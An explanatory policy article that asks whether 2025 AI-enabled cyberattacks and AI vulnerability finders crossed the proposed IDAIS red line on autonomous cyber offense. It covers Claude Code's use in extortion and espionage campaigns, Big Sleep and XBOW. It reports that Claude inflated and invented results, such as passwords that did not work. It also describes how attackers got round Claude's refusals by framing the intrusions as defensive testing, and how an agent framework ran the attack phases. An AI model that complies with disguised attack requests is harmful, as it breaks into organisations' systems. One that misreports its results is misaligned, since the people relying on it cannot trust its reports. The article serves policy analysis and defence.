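# Did AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2025 cross the proposed red line on autonomous cyber offense?

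## What the proposed red line says and what would count as crossing it

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that its proposers say AI systems must never cross, whatever the benefit. In March 2024, a group of leading AI scientists from China and the West proposed several, including one on cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own. Three much-discussed cases of AI in real hacking followed in 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work, though the campaign succeeded in only a small number of cases, according to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches code for security flaws, found real ones. An AI system from the company XBOW topped a ranking on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations offer outsiders for finding and reporting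 flaws in their software. Whether any of these cases crossed the line depends a good deal on how one interprets the eighteen-word sentence that defines it.

### How a cyberattack works, and where AI agents come in

An attack on an organisation usually goes through several stages. The attackers first survey the target to learn which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Then they get in, perhaps with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Once inside, the attackers seek wider permissions and move from one compromised computer to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Finally, they pursue their objective, which is often exfiltration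 (copying data out of the victim's network) and sometimes extortion or sabotage. An end-to-end attack includes all of these stages.

Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can do these things because it is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. People build software called a framework around the model to give it tools, divide the work and track progress. They can also add approval points, where a human must decide before the AI goes on to the next stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents for reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration. Its list of stages does not show how much of any single attack the agents did without help.

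That gap matters, because an end-to-end attack is much harder than any one stage of it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model an attack as a chain in which every stage must succeed. The chance of the whole is then the product of the chances of the stages, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

An agent that gets through each of six stages 80% of the time would complete the whole attack only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A person who steps in wherever the agent gets stuck can raise that rate a lot. So an AI that did most of the work in an attack may still be far from able to carry one out alone.

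### The Beijing wording

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes the red line, here called the Beijing wording: "No AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial ..." The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, produced the statement at its second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The statement's other four red lines cover self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and deception of designers or regulators.

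The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The statement is not binding. The scientists and governance experts who wrote it asked governments to create the registration rules, audits and market-access conditions needed to enforce the red lines.

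The sentence contains four tests.

The words **"able to"** make the line a matter of capability. For the power-seeking line, by contrast, the signatories wrote that no AI system should "take actions" of a certain kind. A model that could carry out a ruinous attack is over the line even if it never does, and the signatories meant to cover systems that a company has developed as well as those it has deployed. A good test in a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for testing attackers or defenders) is therefore relevant evidence, while a lack of real attacks is only weak evidence that no model has crossed the line. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review backed by more than 30 countries, found that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been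 reported". A model able to carry one out could still have existed.

It is less clear whether the ability must belong to the model alone or to the model and its framework together. The signatories wrote "AI system", which most naturally includes both, since a model without tools cannot attack anything. It is harder to say whether safeguards change what a system is able to do. If a company trains a capable model to refuse, one could argue that the system can no longer attack. That argument depends on how reliable the refusals are, and it fails if a determined user can prompt the model into complying.

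The signatories did not define **"autonomously"**. It could mean that no human acts after naming the target, that no human approves the intermediate steps, or that the AI also picks the target. The self-replication line includes the words "without explicit human approval and assistance", but the cyberattack line has no such qualifier. If the same qualifier applied to cyberattacks, an attack whose steps a human genuinely approved would not cross the line, even if each approval took only a few seconds. AI that only helps human attackers does not cross the line either, because the signatories objected only to cyberattacks that AI can carry out autonomously, whereas for weapons of mass destruction they objected to AI that substantially increases people's ability to design them.

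The phrase "execute cyberattacks" covers only actions against a target whose owner has not agreed to them. Bug bounty searches don't count, because the owner has invited them. Finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit for it is not itself an attack, though both are evidence of what a system could do next.

The signatories did not say how large a loss must be to count as "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the possible thresholds vary widely. Anterola and colleagues cite figures from the FBI's complaint centre, which recorded losses of $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints in 2024, or roughly $19,000 per complaint. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which it decides when a model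 needs stronger safeguards, defines "severe harm" as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The highest of these figures is about ten million times the lowest. In ordinary speech a loss of a few million dollars is serious, and nothing in the statement suggests that the signatories meant only national disasters. The test is least suited to espionage. The estimate of global cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use, about $500 billion a year, leaves out stolen intellectual property because its cost is hard to measure.

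The signatories called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a "meaningful risk" of anyone crossing them. They also said developers should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". Taken literally, this would require a developer to show that its model could not cross the line, even if critics had not shown that it did so in 2025.

The burden of proof does not help much in judging particular cases. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, explains why a line must be precise enough to test. It suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them. Policymakers and experts would draw these boundaries, and only then would developers have something definite to prove. The article doubts that the makers of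 today's large language models could prove it: "probably they cannot". If so, every leading developer was already failing the Beijing test of proof, whatever its models did in 2025. The boundaries were still missing in 2026, when *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* treated the point at which AI-enabled cyber risk becomes intolerable as an open question.

### Other versions of the line

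Other groups have drawn the line elsewhere. The broadest version is in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article with contributions from Stuart Russell and eight others. It prohibits AI from breaking into any computer system, even at a human's request. The contributors stressed that listing a red line did not mean they wanted it in law, or that AI systems had already crossed it.

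In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any specific one. Its organisers have revised the accompanying text since the launch (it cites events from 2026), so the table below lists the cyber examples as of mid-2026, which may differ from what signatories saw in 2025.

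AI companies have their own thresholds. OpenAI has two for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", which the company derives from the main ways a model could cause severe harm. Anthropic has had no formal cyber threshold. In 2025 it named cyber operations as a possible danger but put off setting a threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped cyber operations as a category.

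| Version | What crosses it | Must the AI act alone? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing wording, March 2024 (IDAIS) | Ability to carry out damaging cyberattacks | Yes, undefined | "Serious" losses or equivalent, undefined |
| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | Any unauthorised access to a computer system by an AI | No | None needed |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples as of mid-2026 | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance by end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | Yes, in that example | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
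| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Largely: the test is automation | No actual harm needed |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Ability to develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or to devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets | Yes: no human intervention, or only a high-level goal | No actual harm needed |
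| Google DeepMind, September 2025, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm | No: help to humans counts | "Severe scale" |
| Anthropic, since February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues | No threshold | – | – |

The company thresholds trigger safeguards, whereas a full red line would prohibit the model. A model that reaches OpenAI's High level may go on sale once the company judges its safeguards sufficient, and even a Critical model may go ahead under stricter ones. Under the Beijing wording, such a model should not exist if it can do serious damage on its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, argues that OpenAI's levels are hard to use, calling High "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high". It also warns that AI might make human hackers far more capable before it automates anything.

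The versions of the red line differ on so many variables that one event can cross the loosest without crossing the strictest. For example, an agent might break into a small firm through a well-known vulnerability, with a person approving each stage, and copy files worth $20,000. That would cross the World Economic Forum's line. It probably would not cross the Beijing line, given the approvals and the modest loss, unless the attack showed that the agent could have done far worse alone. It would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, since the agent needed no zero-day and no new strategy.

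If a model instead completed an end-to-end attack on a well-defended network in a cyber range, with no help, it would not cross the World Economic Forum's line, because it would not have broken into anything without permission. The result would still be strong evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's High level, and at least some evidence that it had crossed the line under the Beijing wording. The versions can't be ranked from lenient to strict because some concern acts and others concern abilities.

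A model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because skill is only one factor in expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. A model's skill mostly affects the chance of success, while how many people can use the model, and for what, affects the number of attempts.

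The thresholds have changed little since. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, but not for cyber. The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Later that month, Anterola and colleagues still counted Anthropic as having no cyber threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its policy. Two weeks later it rated a model Critical for the first time, and the conditions for that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) were the same as in April 2025. According to the same announcement, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, so by its own assessment none of its models crossed even the lower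 threshold in 2025.

### What the IDAIS scientists said in London

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that IDAIS met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with cyberattacks high on the agenda, and that Bengio, Yao and Russell were among those who signed the resulting declaration. The meeting gave the scientists behind the Beijing wording a chance to say whether anyone had crossed the red line. The declaration's full text is in Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026), a page mostly in Chinese.

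The signatories wrote that "AI-enabled cyberattacks are already upon us" and expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. They said operations that once took specialists weeks "can now be executed by some frontier AI systems", and that such systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

They did not mention their own red line or say that it had been crossed. They came close to conceding that two of its tests, "able to" and "execute", had been met. But they worried about people, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, getting hold of such systems, and they placed the loss of control over autonomous AI among the risks still ahead. They were also describing the models of spring 2026, which were stronger than those of 2025.

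They had wanted no AI system to have this ability when they met in Beijing, but in London they asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, to check users' identities, and to give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models.

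## The extortion and espionage campaigns run through Claude Code

In 2025 Anthropic published accounts of two campaigns in which outsiders used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into real organisations. The first, an extortion campaign, comes closest to the financial losses in the Beijing wording. In the second, an espionage campaign, Claude did much more of the work without direction.

### The extortion campaign

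Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

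Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them, copied records, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. In November, comparing this campaign with the newer one, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal directed the operation and Claude handled the details, but they don't show who made the decisions that matter for the red line.

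Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had received and paid demands in the stated range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims. It described the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

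The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that could work on several targets at once and pick up where it had left off days earlier. They got past Claude's safety training by passing the work off as defensive security testing. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
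| 2. Survey | Mapped networks and picked out valuable systems | Reviewed the findings before Claude went further |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested whether they would work | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Lateral movement | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
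| 5. Data theft | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Made the final decisions on what to exfiltrate and keep |
| 6. Records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

Claude had a lot of freedom between approvals. In one of Anthropic's examples, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted what it had found, all before a human reviewed the results. In a web summary of the full report, Anthropic estimated that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

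Anthropic first wrote in that summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* repeats the wrong figure, describing the agents as "executing thousands of actions per second". Anthropic argued that the speed proved an autonomous model was at work. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can also send several requests per second, so speed alone can't show that Claude was making decisions.

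### Who was behind it

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report did not explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

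Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use a closely watched American one. She suspected that the hackers wanted publicity. Who carried out the attack matters a lot for diplomacy, but it doesn't affect whether the attack crossed the red line.

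### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic wrote that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based these estimates on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work. In the web summary, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90% figure to "the campaign", which sounds like a larger claim because a campaign also includes choosing targets and preparing the attack.

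One of the report's examples makes the figure easier to check. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. The human share of the time is smallest if Claude took four hours and the human two minutes, and largest if Claude took one hour and the human ten minutes:

2 ÷ (2 + 240) ≈ 1%

10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and humans for five to twenty minutes, which gives almost the same range. Measured by time, Anthropic's figure looks reasonable and perhaps even modest. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one operator replaced that team, the human share of the labour was about a tenth, which also fits Anthropic's figure.

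In those few minutes, however, the operator read Claude's findings and approved the exploitation. A judge who takes five minutes to sign a search warrant does little of the work of an investigation, but the police can't search the house without the signature. The campaign was about 90% autonomous by share of work, but humans controlled the escalation points that Anthropic itself considered critical. Tom Uren, a security analyst, accepted both points in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025), saying that Claude did the hands-on hacking while humans kept the "management-level decisions".

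The example also leaves out the building of the framework, which people did and which Klein called the "hardest part of this entire system." That is a good reason to doubt that just anyone could have run this campaign, but a weaker reason to deny that the system was autonomous. People build every AI system, and if the framework is part of the system, building it is part of developing the system rather than using it. Once the framework existed, the operator could enter a target and click a button.

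The approvals matter more because they came during the attack. They may also have been necessary, because Anthropic conceded that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed to have achieved. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is hard to tell how large an obstacle it is. A made-up password wastes little time because it fails as soon as the framework tries it, but a false report of success might end an attack before it has achieved anything. Anthropic described no run in which the attackers left the framework to finish alone.

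### The doubts and the replies

Many security researchers distrusted the report, mostly because they couldn't check it. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that this left defenders with no way to find out whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence.

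Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those defenders but doesn't let outsiders verify the story. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that the outlet's requests for technical information went unanswered. The public evidence for what GTG-1002 did therefore consists almost entirely of Anthropic's own statements.

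Beaumont also objected that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders can already detect. Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos largely agreed in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, though he noted that defenders would have less time to react. Uren answered that the innovation was in the framework, and that a group experimenting with automated espionage would naturally use free tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, made a similar point in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks "trivial" but found the largely self-driven orchestration frightening. Uren and Wilkes have the stronger argument under the Beijing wording, because the signatories did not require an attack to be new or clever.

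TechRadar and Murray both pointed to the low number of successes, and Murray suggested that Claude's false results might explain it. A handful of successes out of 30 targets is a poor record for a reliable weapon, but it's hard to say how poor, because Anthropic was shutting accounts during the campaign and gave no success rate for human hackers against similar targets.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, could not believe that attackers got so much more out of these models than he did. He asked Ars Technica, in a remark TechRadar reprinted, why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work done by AI, not a success rate, and by its account the model often hallucinated for the attackers too. The attackers also had a purpose-built framework,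 which can make a large difference. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* cites tests in which models almost always failed without a specialised toolkit but often succeeded with one. Uren added that errors matter little to a group that has many acceptable targets and doesn't mind getting caught.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often humans had to intervene and how reliable the output was. The estimate of four to six decision points partly answers the second question, but it counts only planned approvals and leaves out any repairs in between. Anthropic published no failure rates. These gaps are the biggest obstacle to judging whether the red line was crossed, because without failure rates for each stage, nobody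 can estimate how often the whole chain would have worked unattended.

Anthropic and its critics agree that Claude produced false results, but disagree about whether to call such a system autonomous. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the need for human correction "aligns more with advanced automation than true autonomy".

Others suspected a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and it used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, but LeCun also worked for a competitor. The report is poor advertising, because in it Anthropic tells customers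 that spies tricked its product into attacking companies and governments. Anthropic also included most of the facts that critics used to argue its headline was overstated. This doesn't show that the account is accurate, but it makes outright invention less likely.

### The case for a turning point

*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security firm Irregular, made the fullest case that the model's role in attacks had changed. Earlier attackers had asked a chatbot for help with a script or an error message, but in this campaign the model was the main operator, and humans set the objectives and rough limits. A general-purpose model with ordinary security tools covered much of the workload of an advanced intrusion team. The attackers had focused on connecting these components rather than on exotic malware. Irregular expected other states to copy the method first, then capable groups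 outside government. It conceded that human checking had slowed the campaign and remained a barrier to hands-off attacks.

Irregular is an interested party. It runs attack simulations with AI labs and, under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic on cyber evaluations of the Claude 4 models.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank without that business interest, reaches a similar view. Its memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, with an unknown impact.

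Some of the coverage went further than Anthropic had. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* called the campaign "fully automated", and CyberScoop's article opened by saying that at least 30 organisations were breached, though 30 was the number of targets. Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The Council on Foreign Relations article declared a new era but also said the attack was not entirely autonomous. Members of the House Committee on Homeland Security called the incident "a significant inflection point" in a letter that CyberScoop quoted, while the committee's headline described the operation as only partially autonomous. No named expert appears to have said that the campaign crossed a red line.

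Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026, when *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Guru, Moix and Klein attributed GTG-1002's higher score to its attack framework, which let Claude link many stages of an attack together.

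The comparison suggests that GTG-1002 was unusual, since only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. But the score measures how much concern a case deserves, so a high one does not mean that the attack succeeded or did much damage. The comparison also isn't independent confirmation, because Klein's team had published the original account. The method spread at least to some extent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russia-linked espionage group that used AI to automate and speed up its operations.

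### How the campaigns fare on the four tests

Both campaigns meet the criterion of executing cyberattacks because Claude worked inside networks without their owners' consent. This holds even though the attackers fooled the model by presenting the work as defensive testing.

The espionage campaign shows that Claude and its framework could complete every stage of an intrusion, from surveying the target to stealing data, with a human checking the results and approving the next step. It does not show whether they could have done so without those checks. But it weakens the argument that a model trained to refuse cannot carry out attacks, since the attackers got around Claude's refusals for long enough to break into several organisations.

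The espionage campaign falls short of the red line most clearly on autonomy. Humans chose the targets and approved the main escalations, so the campaign doesn't qualify if "autonomously" means that the AI picks the target or that no human approves the intermediate steps. It would qualify only under a much looser definition that requires the AI to do most of the work between approvals. The extortion campaign is harder to classify because Anthropic said in August that Claude made strategic decisions, but said in November that humans directed the operation.

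Anthropic gave no figure for losses in the espionage campaign, and the value of stolen secrets is hard to estimate even for the victims. In the extortion campaign, the smallest stated demand was $75,000, about four times the average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2024, so a single payment could count as a serious loss for a small organisation. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been less than 1% of the billion-dollar threshold in California's SB 53.

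## Big Sleep and XBOW: AI that finds vulnerabilities

The spies who used Claude had to check its work because it sometimes made up results. Google's Big Sleep and XBOW's AI system needed much less human help, partly because a computer can often check their results. If an agent claims that an input crashes a program, another program can test the claim by running that input.

### How an agent searches for a vulnerability

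Security teams automated this search long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It works quickly but without analyzing the code's logic, so it can miss a flaw that only a very specific input triggers. Web scanners check a site for known signs of vulnerabilities, and often raise so many false alarms that they create more work than they save.

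An AI agent works more like a human researcher. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's method. The agent reads the source code and guesses where a flaw might be. It runs the program to test this, revises the guess and tries again, until it either gives up or writes a bug report with steps that reproduce the failure. The method suits errors in how a program handles memory, because existing tools can detect those errors very reliably. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by its Opus 4.6 model, and all of them were real.

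On HackerOne, XBOW's agent had no source code, so it probed live websites. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes "validators" built to confirm each finding. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, a validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the code ran. Some validators use a language model. But NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW, credited its success to checks that don't use one.

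### Big Sleep

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a project in which Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, gave language models specialised research tools. Project Zero then worked with Google DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI agent that found its first real-world vulnerability in autumn 2024, in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

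People did much of the preparation. They chose SQLite, collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones by hand and asked the agent to look for related flaws. The researchers thought this approach suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search because it gave them a concrete place to start.

The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the rest. Its first test failed because a component was missing, so it looked for a substitute. It eventually crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for, and accurately reported the cause. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

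The researchers then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing, but hadn't found it after 150 CPU-hours. They cautioned that their fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and that the usual fuzzing set-ups had missed the bug because they left out the affected component or used an older version of it. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective. The find showed that an agent could do real vulnerability research, but not that it was better than existing tools.

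In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2025), announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. He said the flaw was "known only to threat actors", who were about to use it, and he believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. According to Techzine, Google's threat intelligence team had already seen signs of preparation but couldn't identify the underlying flaw until Big Sleep found it.

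SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to give details of how it had foiled the attackers. The flaw is public, but outsiders can't check who knew about it or how close they were to using it. Human analysts also provided the lead, so the case is better evidence of useful teamwork between humans and AI than of AI autonomy.

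On 4 August 2025, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities it had reported from Big Sleep (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*). They included flaws in FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and ImageMagick, which edits images. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw on its own, and a human expert reviewed the flaw before Google reported it. Unlike the approvals in the espionage campaign, this review came after the agent had finished, and its purpose was to spare developers false reports.

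According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and a tool called CodeMender now run every 24 hours to check changes to the Chrome browser's code. In May 2026 this process stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one. Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. These fixes can't all be credited to Big Sleep, because the Chrome team built another AI bug-finder in early 2026 and Google didn't say how many bugs each tool found. Fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

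### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

XBOW announced in June 2025 that its system had topped HackerOne's US ranking. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed this in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. In August, Waisman (2025) added in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also ranked first globally for the second quarter.

The ranking used reputation points, which reward quantity as well as quality. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker gains 7 points when an organisation accepts a report, plus 10 to 50 for a bounty, depending on how large it is by that organisation's standards. The hacker loses 5 points if the organisation judges the report not applicable. An accepted report with the smallest class of bounty therefore earns 17 points and one with the largest earns 57, so four minor finds earn more (68 points) than one severe find.

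XBOW filed nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes that it published in June add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged: accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative: no fix required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total and 49% of those they had decided on. Many of the duplicates were presumably real flaws that someone else had reported first. Still, these figures contradict XBOW's statement in the same post that the owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue.

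Over 90 days, organisations rated 54 of XBOW's submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are about twice the number of accepted reports, so many must belong to reports that organisations had not accepted, and we can't tell from them how many of the accepted flaws were critical. HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents on its platform in 2025, which gives some outside support for the overall scale.

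XBOW advertised its system as needing "no human input", but people helped set up its work and checked the results. Staff helped interpret the bug bounty rules and built a scoring system to pick promising targets. Its founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that someone has to give the system a web address and perhaps login details. The security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. Engineers also improved the system if a task took more than 100 attempts.

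Prins told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on HackerOne's Impact scale, which measures the average number of reputation points per bounty. The maximum is 50, and a medium bounty earns 15. Prins thought AI would struggle with flaws in a company's own workflows, because finding them requires understanding what the application is for.

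Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, called the flaws XBOW found "surface material". Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said such flaws are relatively easy to test for and to confirm with software.

De Moor disagreed with Koran and promised to publish more complex examples. XBOW had already named one notable find, a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' software for connecting to company networks. The vulnerability affected more than 2,000 machines. Ellis didn't dismiss the simpler flaws, because the internet is full of them and an AI system can search for them day and night. Simple flaws matter for the red line because a criminal can do a lot of damage with one.

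Critics also thought it unfair to rank a funded company against individuals. HackerOne began listing companies and individuals separately in August 2025, according to its *Hacking in the Age of AI*. That month XBOW stopped competing for rank and focused on its customers. Its bounties had brought in less than the system cost to run.

### Does finding vulnerabilities count as cyber offence?

Big Sleep and XBOW could find vulnerabilities with little human help once people had chosen the targets. In that respect, they were more autonomous than Claude was in the espionage campaign, though their task was much narrower.

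Big Sleep and XBOW did not execute cyberattacks in the sense of the Beijing wording. Google started the Big Sleep searches, and the agent tested software that it could run without touching anyone else's network. XBOW tested live websites, but their owners had invited hackers to do so, and it stopped once it had proved that a flaw existed. Neither system caused any reported loss.

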